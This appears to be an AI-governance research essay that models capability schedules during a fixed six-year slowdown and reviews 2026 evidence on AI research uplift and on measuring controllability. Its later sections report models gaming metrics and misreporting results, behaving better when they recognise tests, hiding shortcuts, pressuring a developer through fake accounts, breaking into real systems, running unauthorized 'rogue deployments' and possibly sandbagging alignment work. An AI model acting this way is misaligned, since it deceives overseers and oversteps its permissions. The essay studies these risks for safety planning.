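### What carries over to a slowdown of fixed length

In Bostrom's model, the decision-maker chooses how long to wait before handoff. If handoff instead happens after six years under every schedule, the same number of people die of ordinary causes before it, and those who survive a successful handoff can expect the same future. The schedules then differ only in the chance of catastrophe at handoff. People who disagree about future generations can therefore agree on the schedule, as long as it does not change how dangerous the years before handoff are.

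Bostrom's rates can be applied to the earlier six-year timetables. This calculation assumes that Phase 2 begins when capabilities reach the minimum handoff level, step 11 of 12, and that risk falls by 5% a year in both Phase 1 and Phase 2c.

| | Front-loaded | Even | Back-loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at or above the minimum handoff level | 4.2 years | 6 months | 2 months |
| Share of the initial risk left at handoff | 41% | 50% | 61% |
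| Risk at handoff, if it starts at 20% | 8.2% | 9.9% | 12.1% |

Front-loading does best because it includes the first 1.3 years of Phase 2, when research progresses faster than in Phase 1. Progress then falls back to the Phase 1 rate, so it makes no difference whether the remaining years come before or after AGI. A schedule that kept capabilities low and then reached the handoff level 1.3 years before the deadline would also leave 41% of the risk. On these numbers, developers need a year or so with a model capable of taking over. A case for four years would need different assumptions, such as a longer burst of research progress than Bostrom assumes or much slower progress with weak models.

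The model also leaves out the chance that the new system escapes during the pause, which would give developers a reason to shorten it. If the initial risk is 20%, extending the pause from 0.3 to 1.3 years lowers the risk at handoff from 10.4% to 8.2%, so the extra year is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control during it is below about 2.4%. If the initial risk is 50%, the threshold is about 6.9%.

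A version of Bostrom's model with safety tests gives another reason to leave some time at the end. In this version, nobody knows the true risk when AGI arrives, and it is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Developers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk. They launch soon if the results are good and wait if they are bad. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

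With a fixed deadline, developers can respond to a failed test only in the time that remains. A back-loaded schedule that reaches the handoff level two months before the end leaves them very little time, so even good tests would do little to change the outcome.

### How a pause could make the later rise faster

Bostrom lists overhang among the ways a pause could go wrong but leaves it out of his equations. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, an earlier blog post from around late 2023, includes overhang in its model. The post estimates how fast capabilities would rise during an "explosive takeoff", which begins when AI can automate about 90% of cognitive work.

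The model measures capability as the sum, on a logarithmic scale, of investment in training, computing power per dollar (hardware efficiency), and capability per unit of computing power (software efficiency). Each can improve by a fixed total amount, and the improvement still available is its overhang. Takeoff starts when the sum reaches 36, equivalent to 10³⁶ units of computation.

Because the threshold for takeoff is fixed, using less of one pool means using more of the others. If a pause on software research leaves software two orders of magnitude lower, hardware and investment must make up the difference to reach the threshold. Two extra orders of magnitude of software improvement then remain available when takeoff begins.

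Speed at the start of takeoff is the sum over the three pools of

initial size × share remaining × yearly rate of use

Software is the largest pool, and AI researchers can use it up fastest. Its rate also grows with the fourth root of investment. The reasoning is that a hundred times more investment buys a computer that can run ten times as many copies of the finished model, but those copies produce only about 3.2 times as much research because they partly duplicate each other's work.

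The main simulation modeled faster spending and did not include a pause. Using up the investment pool three times faster before takeoff raised the peak speed from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Without the effect of running more copies, it rose only from 25.5 to 28, so nearly all of the increase depends on that assumption. The author, who spent 33 hours on the post, treats the numbers as illustrations and extends the result to software pauses by argument rather than simulation.

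The extension is reasonable for a pause on software alone. If software, hardware and investment were all frozen together, takeoff would come later but with the same mix of all three, and the model would give the same peak speed. A pause would also leave peak speed unchanged if investment would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway. One commenter objected to treating the investment pool as fixed, since growing spending on AI chips doubles it every couple of years, and thought the model therefore undervalued spending heavily now.

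The AI Futures Project later estimated that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. This implies a much stronger backfire effect than the fourth-root rule, under which ten times the investment makes software progress only about 1.8 times faster. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap between them gives some idea of how uncertain the size of the effect is.

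The model is little help in choosing between schedules. If all three reach the same capability after six years with the same investment and hardware, they must also have the same software efficiency. The overhang at handoff and the peak speed afterwards are then the same for all three. These outcomes differ only if one schedule involves building more computers than another, or if the slowdown ends early.

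### Whether each extra year is worth more or less than the last

Let *V*(*d*) be the chance of a good outcome after a pause of *d* years. If *V* is concave, each added year helps less than the one before, and short pauses provide much of the benefit. If *V* is convex, each added year helps more than the one before, and short pauses do little.

Bostrom's Phase 2 is a concave case because researchers solve the easiest problems first. People who expect this also tend to value modest preparation, such as getting AI to work on the hardest problems a few months sooner.

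Three main arguments support convexity. First, success may require solving several problems, and solving all of them correctly. Second, human intelligence enhancement could produce cohorts of much more capable researchers during a long pause. Third, humanity might reach a threshold of good judgement after which it handles AI sensibly, which would make the last stretch of work before the threshold very valuable.

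The second of these hardly matters over six years, because the cohorts would need time to grow up. The first does. In an example from the debate, the chance of solving one problem after *x* years is

*f*(*x*) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10)

The chance of solving one problem, *f*, rises from 50% at the start to 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. With four such problems, the chance of solving them all is *f*⁴, which rises from 6% to 32% to 59%, and the second decade adds slightly more than the first. This curve is convex for exactly the first ten years, meaning that each year adds more than the last, and after that each year adds less. Both sides could be right about different lengths of pause, and a six-year slowdown would fall entirely within the convex part.

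The best schedule depends on how returns change with time spent at *each capability level*. Suppose there are two models, and any given amount of time with the stronger one is worth twice as much as the same time with the weaker one. In the concave case, let the value of *x* years be proportional to √*x*, and in the convex case to *x*². The table shows the combined value from both models as a share of the best possible total.

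| Years with weaker and stronger model | Concave (√*x*) | Convex (*x*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 6 | 89% | 100% |
| 1.2 and 4.8 | 100% | 66% |
| 3 and 3 | 95% | 38% |
| 6 and 0 | 45% | 50% |

If returns are concave, it is better to spread the time across levels, with more of it at the more productive one, so capabilities rise fairly quickly and then slow down. If returns are convex, it is better to spend all the time at one level. In this example that is the stronger model's level, but if danger or the kind of work favoured the weaker model, the same argument would support holding capabilities at the weaker model's level for a long time and raising them late. Someone unsure of the shape of the returns might still choose to concentrate on the stronger model in this example, since doing so loses at most 11%, while an equal split could lose 62%.

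That reasoning adds up the value of time at different capability levels, which fails if success requires solving several problems and some of them get attention only at a particular level. Suppose two of the four problems need strong models, and people will work on the other two only while models are weak. Splitting six years equally between the levels gives about a 12.4% chance of solving all four, compared with 11.2% for spending all six at one level. So when several problems must all be solved, each extra year of pause can be worth more than the last, and dividing the time can still be better. This result depends on people having some reason to stop working on the other problems once strong models exist. Work on treaties or institutions, for instance, could continue throughout.

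### What these models leave out

A model of the scheduling problem itself would choose the whole capability curve *c*(*t*). Let *h*(*c*) be the yearly rate of losing control at capability *c*, and *r*(*c*) the rate at which safety work reduces the risk at handoff. The chance of getting through a slowdown of length *T* is then

exp[−∫*h*(*c*(*t*))d*t*] × {1 − *p*₀ exp[−∫*r*(*c*(*t*))d*t*]}

with both integrals running from 0 to *T*. If the rates depend only on the current capability, the solution is simple. There is one best level, and developers should reach it as fast as they can and stay there. If it is below the handoff level, they climb the rest of the way at the end. The best level rises with the risk still expected at handoff, because research is worth more when the handoff looks dangerous.

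None of the models reported here has both functions. In Bostrom's model, safety work has different rates before and after AGI, but there is no *h*. The economist Charles Jones models a danger that accumulates with use. In the version that Houlden explains in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), society can switch AI on for a while, at a growing risk to its existence, and then shut it off. Houlden also explores adding safety progress from a pause. But AI in this model is either on or off, so society does not choose how quickly it improves.

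As in the invented example, the simple solution would no longer hold if returns diminished at each level or if a fast climb were dangerous. Developers would also have to choose the level without knowing *h*, and if the agreement could collapse, *T* would become a random variable that might depend on the schedule. The backfire model could supply the speed of the rise after a collapse, but it does not estimate how much more dangerous a faster rise would be.

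## Experiments on how much AI systems help with research

Every comparison of schedules so far has used invented figures for how productive research is at each level of AI capability. In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured how much AI helps. Most studied programming or the development of stronger AI, and very few studied safety research, so choosing a schedule from their results requires some inference.

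### How much faster AI companies work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran an early trial from February to June 2025 in which experienced open-source developers took 20% longer over their tasks when they used AI tools. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that a larger follow-up with newer tools gave an unreliable estimate, because some developers held back the tasks where they expected AI to save them the most time. METR (2026) therefore treats the new estimate as probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds up developers.

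AI companies have since measured how much AI helps their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

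*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of how long a task can be if AI must succeed at it 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes. Some staff requests may be impossible for anyone, which would make the models look less reliable than they are. Still, anyone who planned a slowdown around benchmark scores could badly overestimate how much work researchers can hand over to AI unchecked.

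METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied how fast its models' scores rose on an index that combines many benchmarks. They estimated that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times its old level. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

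Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check might have been the most useful part for choosing a schedule, because faster research makes handoff safer only if enough of it is safety research.

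To double the pace of capabilities, AI must speed up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. Capabilities grow through better software and through more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If the total doubles from two units to four and computing power still contributes one, software must contribute three. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour, *L*, and on computing power for experiments, *K*. In a simple model where both matter equally,

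software progress ∝ √*L* × √*K*

so if AI speeds up only the labour, it must do so by the square of the gain in software progress, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's very uncertain guess to about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times, but self-reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and pointed out that people give poorly calibrated answers to questions like these.

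The same formula gives a rough figure for safety research. If safety work depends on experiments as much as capabilities work does, and its computing power stays fixed, making researchers ten times faster multiplies their output by √10, or about 3.2. This is close to the increase from 3 units a year to 10 between levels 2 and 3 of the worked example. A slowdown could increase output further by moving computing power from capabilities to safety experiments. Conceptual work needs little computing power, so its output would rise by the full factor of ten if AI were as useful for it as for code.

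### Research that a computer can score

AI does best where a program can score each attempt. It has proved major theorems, and software can check such proofs line by line. In machine learning, the nearest equivalents are speed contests. The AI company Prime Intellect had AI models try to cut the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in about nine days, closing 81.7% of the gap, and the next best model closed 53.6%. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

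In a similar contest to train an image classifier, Fable cut the human record from 1.98 seconds to 1.828, while two other models couldn't improve on it. But even automatic scoring needs some human checking. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes how Fable also gamed the rules, partly knowingly, and how people had to regrade much of its work.

At least one experiment has applied this approach to alignment. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model supervises a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a study by Wen and colleagues in which agents working in parallel improved this kind of training and beat a limited human comparison. This is direct evidence that AI can already do some alignment research. However, the agents could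 make progress because a program measured the stronger model's performance. When people supervise a model that really is smarter than they are, they may have no correct answers to score it against.

Formal proof has a similar gap. Software can confirm that a safety guarantee follows from its definitions, but people still have to decide whether the definition of "safe" is right.

### Open-ended research

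Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models could invent a training method on their own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares their methods with a recent human one that teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the paper that introduced the human method. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

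Both models also inflated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up left out the reruns. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did not match the human paper's result, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. So models have trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

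Kirgis and colleagues ran a broader test. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would. One of the questions, about how well people can control the personas that language models adopt, is close to safety research. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the reviewers clearly rejected both.

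Most of the failures came from poor judgement. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

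Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, also acknowledge that their known position in the debate about self-improving AI could have influenced the study. But bias alone seems unlikely to explain scores this low, and other tests showed the same weakness. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is a large part of safety research, its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

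Newer models have not closed the gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's own work tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In late 2026, a safety researcher can hand much of the engineering to AI but has to supply most of the judgement.

### Conceptual reasoning and an earlier handoff

If models lack judgement, developers could train it directly. Companies have commercial reasons to improve coding and an easy way to score it, so coding improves quickly while conceptual reasoning lags, but handoff requires both. If developers scale up until conceptual reasoning is good enough, the model will be stronger than necessary at nearly everything else, including skills that would help it deceive its overseers. Training in conceptual reasoning would let a weaker model qualify for handoff. Developers would reach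 that model sooner, contain it more easily and have more time to test it.

In one version of this argument, a company is three months ahead of a reckless rival, and building much more powerful AI safely would take 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress at the normal human pace. To fit that into three months, the company would have to work 100 to 500 times faster. Research that people check as it proceeds might be only ten times faster than normal, so the company would have to hand the research over to AI early and stop checking it.

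In a six-year slowdown, the same work requires a speed-up of only about 6 to 31 times over the four-year hold in the front-loaded example. Supervised research at ten times the normal pace would produce 40 years' worth of work in that time, which might be enough. The argument for an early handoff therefore weakens as the time spent with strong models grows, but better conceptual reasoning would be useful either way.

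Training models to reason better about strategy could also make them more dangerous. They might be better at recognising tests and more inclined to reflect on whether they share their developers' goals. The benefit depends on developers using the improvement to stop at a lower level of general capability. Suppose the training lowered the minimum handoff level in the twelve-step example from step 11 to step 9. Developers could then hold at step 10. If they continued to step 12 to keep to the timetable, they would hand over to a model that was as strong as it would have been without the training, and better at strategy.

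Training models for conceptual work also requires someone to grade their answers. Automatic scoring drove the gains in mathematics and coding, but METR's test with philosophical arguments suggests that models cannot yet grade conceptual work well enough themselves.

Some opponents of front-loading think alignment research is not limited by the things AI does well now or is on track to do well. They think this is especially true of the exceptional work that would bring a solution much closer. If they are right, raising capabilities early would add danger and produce little useful research.

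The experiments partly support this objection, but engineering still takes up researchers' time. If a safety researcher spends half the week on code and experiments, and AI takes over that half completely, the researcher can get twice as much done. A tenfold gain would need AI to help with the other half too. That may be possible, since expert reviewers were impressed by some of the directions the agents proposed in the Kirgis study. The agents had trouble following up on those directions, but better training might fix some of that.

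### The limit set by human understanding

Research uplift also depends on how much people must understand before they rely on the results. The plan for a company with a short lead predicted that this would make the multiplier level off. Amdahl's law, which Kapoor and Narayanan apply to AI research, shows how. Let *h* be the share of the original working time that people must still put in themselves to read, check and understand the work, and suppose AI does the rest *s* times faster. The research uplift is then

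*U* = 1/[*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*]

However fast the AI gets, *U* can never exceed 1/*h*.

| Share of the work people must still do | AI does the rest 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 |

If people must do a tenth of the work, doing the rest 100 times faster instead of 10 times faster raises the uplift by 74%, but a further increase to 1,000 times faster raises it by only 8%.

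The earlier worked example shows how large a gain in research would justify the extra danger. The front-loaded schedule holds at level 3 for four years. An alternative is to spend one year at level 1, four at level 2 and only the last at level 3. The next table gives the total risk of each schedule, depending on how productive research is at level 3, with the yield at level 2 fixed at 3 units a year.

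| Units of research a year at level 3 | Four years at level 3 | Four years at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.5% | 47.7% |
| 4 | 44.4% | 45.6% |
| 5 | 38.5% | 43.6% |
| 10 | 21.8% | 35.1% |

Holding at level 3 is better than holding at level 2 if it yields more than about 3.7 units a year, roughly a quarter more than level 2 does. A 74% gain in uplift would easily be enough, but an 8% gain would not. The exact threshold depends on the invented risk figures, but if human understanding limits the uplift, the best level for a long hold may be well below the highest level that developers can control.

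Nobody seems to have measured *h* for alignment research. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that humans made only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its research. This may not mean that *h* is small, because *h* is a share of time and the few decisions left to people may be the slow ones. Misleading write-ups make *h* larger, because readers who can't trust a result have to redo part of the work. Epoch's researchers had to check everything their models submitted.

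People can reduce *h* when they can check a result without following how the AI found it. For example, proof-checking software can verify mathematics, and a separate team can repeat an experiment. Clearer explanations would help too. Developers can work on all of these during a hold, so uplift may keep growing while capabilities stay fixed. After a full handoff, people no longer have to approve the work, which removes this limit on its speed but also their chance to catch mistakes.

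### Predicting the uplift from later models

Choosing a schedule requires knowing how uplift changes as capabilities rise, but most of these studies measured it at only one or two capability levels. Epoch's test used a single human method, and Kirgis and colleagues used two papers. Repeating such tests on later models is difficult because those models may have trained on the published answers, as GPT-6 Astra probably had. Each generation then needs new questions, and a higher score may just mean that the questions were easier. Comparing companies' progress from year to year is also difficult, because the tools around the models improve and staff get better at using them.

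A more useful experiment would give the same unpublished alignment questions to models of different strength at the same time and record how long people needed to understand and check each answer. This would show whether stronger models produce more safety research that people can rely on, at least up to the strongest model tested.

Extrapolating further would still be risky, and recent forecasts have been inaccurate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's estimate for Anthropic was much higher. Owen and Bye think that recent models do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have, so a weakness in judgement today may not last. Progress could also run into new obstacles. Kapoor and Narayanan point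 out that companies did not realise how much energy infrastructure they would need until they began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

Later models might also hold back on purpose. A scheming model could do excellent engineering, which people can check, while giving subtly bad advice on alignment, which they can't. Automatically scored tests would then show high research uplift, even if the uplift was low or negative for the conceptual work that matters most at handoff. Tests on current models can't establish how likely this is in more capable ones.

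## Evidence on how well controllability can be measured

A front-loaded schedule spends most of its time near the maximum controllable level, so overestimating that level does the most harm under this schedule. To find the level, developers have to estimate what a model could do if it worked against their precautions, and how often the precautions would stop it. Controllability, strictly defined, does not depend on whether the model would try, but companies' safety arguments also rely heavily on evidence that it wouldn't.

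### How a company argues that risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026, including one that it kept for internal use. The report divides misalignment into several kinds and treats the risk from each as a product:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to act against their overseers without the company noticing. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did, as Mowshowitz notes in his commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

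Mistakes in the company's estimates would then multiply. Suppose it puts the chance of severe misalignment at 5% and expects its safeguards to miss 10% of the resulting harm. The expected harm is then 0.5% of what severe misalignment would cause without safeguards. If the model can hide what it does, both estimates may be too low. If the true figures were five times higher, at 25% and 50%, the expected harm would be 12.5%, or twenty-five times the original estimate.

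Anthropic rated its models' misalignment risk as "low", although its individual claims pointed to "very low", to allow for uncertainty. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the "low" rating as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

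If risk is low because models are weak, that reason for confidence disappears as they get stronger. Developers on a front-loaded schedule would deliberately give it up within two years. Safety would then have to depend on the precautions, which the reviewers trusted less.

METR had already reached a similar view of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust against security measures. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months. It also acknowledged that the companies could have withdrawn silently, and that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

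### Tests of capability

Developers can misjudge what level of capability is controllable just by underestimating what a model can do. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, METR tried and failed in June 2026 to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work on its own at software tasks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguish between strong models because the models score near the top. Such a test gives only a lower limit on capability. Anyone who treats that limit as an estimate will think the model is weaker, and so easier to control, than it is.

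Even with good access, evaluators may disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen extensive private data by then. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that the company's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

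This kind of disagreement is awkward for a front-loaded schedule, because someone has to announce that the rise in capabilities is over, and for months the evidence may support either ending it or continuing.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Some models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic found a "moderate effect" of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6. Upstox reports that the model generally complied more with safety expectations when it thought it was under scrutiny. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that this model would sabotage the company's work, and disagreed mainly on the grounds that the model's awareness of tests might weaken the alignment results.

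The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, produced the clearest example of the problem while testing something else, the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

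Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models behaved better. Better training may have improved them, or they may have recognised that they were being evaluated. The scores look the same in both cases, but an improvement from training should carry over to real work, while one that depends on recognising an evaluation may not.

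Choosing transcripts in which the model never mentions a test helps only a little, since a model can suspect a test without writing that down. Anthropic also cautions, in a post on auditing its models, that failure rates may differ partly because the auditors did not find the situation most likely to make a particular model fail.

If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and sound models always pass the tests, then passing lowers the chance of misalignment to 1.1% when the tests catch 90% of misaligned models, but only to 8.2% when they catch 20%. The value of a pass therefore depends on the detection rate among dangerously misaligned models, and developers have few confirmed examples to measure it on. Mowshowitz argues that test awareness makes tests least reliable for this group, because misaligned models have the most reason to behave well when watched.

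### When training changes the evidence

Written reasoning gives overseers a second source of evidence, but training can change what a model writes without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

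Anyone who tracked only the openly discussed shortcuts would have seen a large improvement. Google must have had some other way to identify shortcuts, presumably from what the model did. There may be no second measure for research that people can't easily check. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The company caught this one accident, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a similar difficulty throughout the field. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra adds that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether stronger systems might try to undermine human control.

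A long hold could make this worse. Over four years at one capability level, developers would keep adjusting their models against the same tests, and each adjustment could make the tests less reliable. Developers would need to reserve some tests that they never train against, even indirectly.

### Faults in the precautions

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during evaluations. The evaluators told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic found three of the cases in July by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and the company came across the fourth case in August while collecting material for METR.

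The fourth case dated from January, so it took about seven months to find. In the twelve-step example, a fast climb could raise capabilities by three and a half steps in that time.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and no others as bad, which is fairly strong evidence about incidents of that type. The search also shows how much oversight already depends on the models. If a future Claude were scheming, its reviews of its own transcripts would be much weaker evidence.

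Other precautions have also failed without being noticed. Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. Earlier in 2026, in its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think the errors posed significant risks at that level of capability, but said the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

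That admission supports raising capabilities more slowly. It also suggests using the early years of the slowdown to look for problems that can be found without a stronger model, such as a test computer being connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents to operational security but also names two alignment issues, one of which is motivated reasoning. A better-configured computer would have contained the model but would not have corrected its motivated reasoning.

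### A model that failed its tests

Some of the evidence is encouraging. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped it after internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it was less honest about what it had or hadn't done and more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

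In this case, the tests found a fault, and the company gave up a release because of it. So measurement can work well enough to change a decision, at least when the fault appears under testing. Outsiders can't tell how many similar faults the tests have missed.

Astra was more capable but also worse behaved, so developers cannot assume that the next model will be at least as safe as the last. If capabilities keep rising, some of what people have learned about each model will not apply to the next. During a hold, developers can keep studying the same model, or replace it with another of similar strength and compare the two.

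### What a quiet year proves

Waiting to see whether anything goes wrong is a poor way to judge the risk of rare catastrophes. Suppose developers think that the yearly chance of losing control at the top level is equally likely to be 3% or 15%. A year without disaster has a 97% chance of happening in the first case and an 85% chance in the second. After one such year, the probability that they are in the safer case rises only from 50% to 53%. After four, when the front-loaded hold is already over, it is 63%.

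Smaller failures are easier to count. Nine bad runs out of 43 is a rate of 21%, but with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. To show with 95% confidence that a rarer failure happens less than once in a thousand runs, testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure, and those runs have to resemble real use closely enough for the model to behave the same way.

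Near misses therefore provide much of the useful evidence. Researchers could use an honest record of them to distinguish a 3% risk from a 15% risk far sooner than by waiting for a catastrophe, provided that small failures have the same causes as large ones.

### The example with a misjudged risk

In the earlier six-year example, the top level, level 3, had a 3% yearly chance of losing control, and front-loading did best. Suppose developers believe the chance is 3% but it is actually 15%.

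| | Front-loaded | Even | Back-loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing control before handoff | 48.1% | 28.6% | 15.8% |
| Chance that handoff fails, if it happens | 11.1% | 24.7% | 42.7% |
| Total risk | 53.9% | 46.2% | 51.8% |

The even schedule now does best. Front-loading still produces the most research, but almost half the time nobody is in control by the end to use it. One wrong number has raised total risk by about 32 percentage points for the front-loaded schedule, 16 for the even one and 7 for the back-loaded one.

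Front-loading can be better than the even schedule even when the risk is in doubt. If the risk is either 3% or 15%, and developers must choose a schedule at the start and keep to it, front-loading is better as long as the chance of the 15% case is below about 52%. On these numbers, front-loading is still better for someone who thinks a serious misjudgment is possible but unlikely, though the evidence from 2026 makes it hard to be sure that it is unlikely.

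### Lopsided errors and safety margins

If developers underestimate controllability, they stop at too low a capability level and waste research time, but they can usually correct the mistake by running more tests and moving up a year later. If they overestimate it, they may lose control, and by then it is too late to use what they learn.

The difference is smaller under a deadline, because wasted years cannot be recovered and a handoff that fails for lack of research is as irreversible as an escape. The next table compares the original front-loaded schedule with two more cautious plans. All three spend the first year at level 1.

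| Plan | Total risk if level 3 carries 3% a year | Total risk if it carries 15% |
|---|---|---|
| One year at level 2, then four at level 3 | 21.8% | 53.9% |
| Four years at level 2, then one at level 3 | 35.1% | 43.1% |
| Two years at level 2, with tests, then choose | 23.9% | 43.1% |

The second plan keeps a large safety margin regardless of the evidence. It does 11 percentage points better than the even schedule if the risk is 15%, but 13 points worse if the risk is 3%. A fixed margin this wide is therefore worthwhile only if the higher risk is more than about 55% likely to be the true one.

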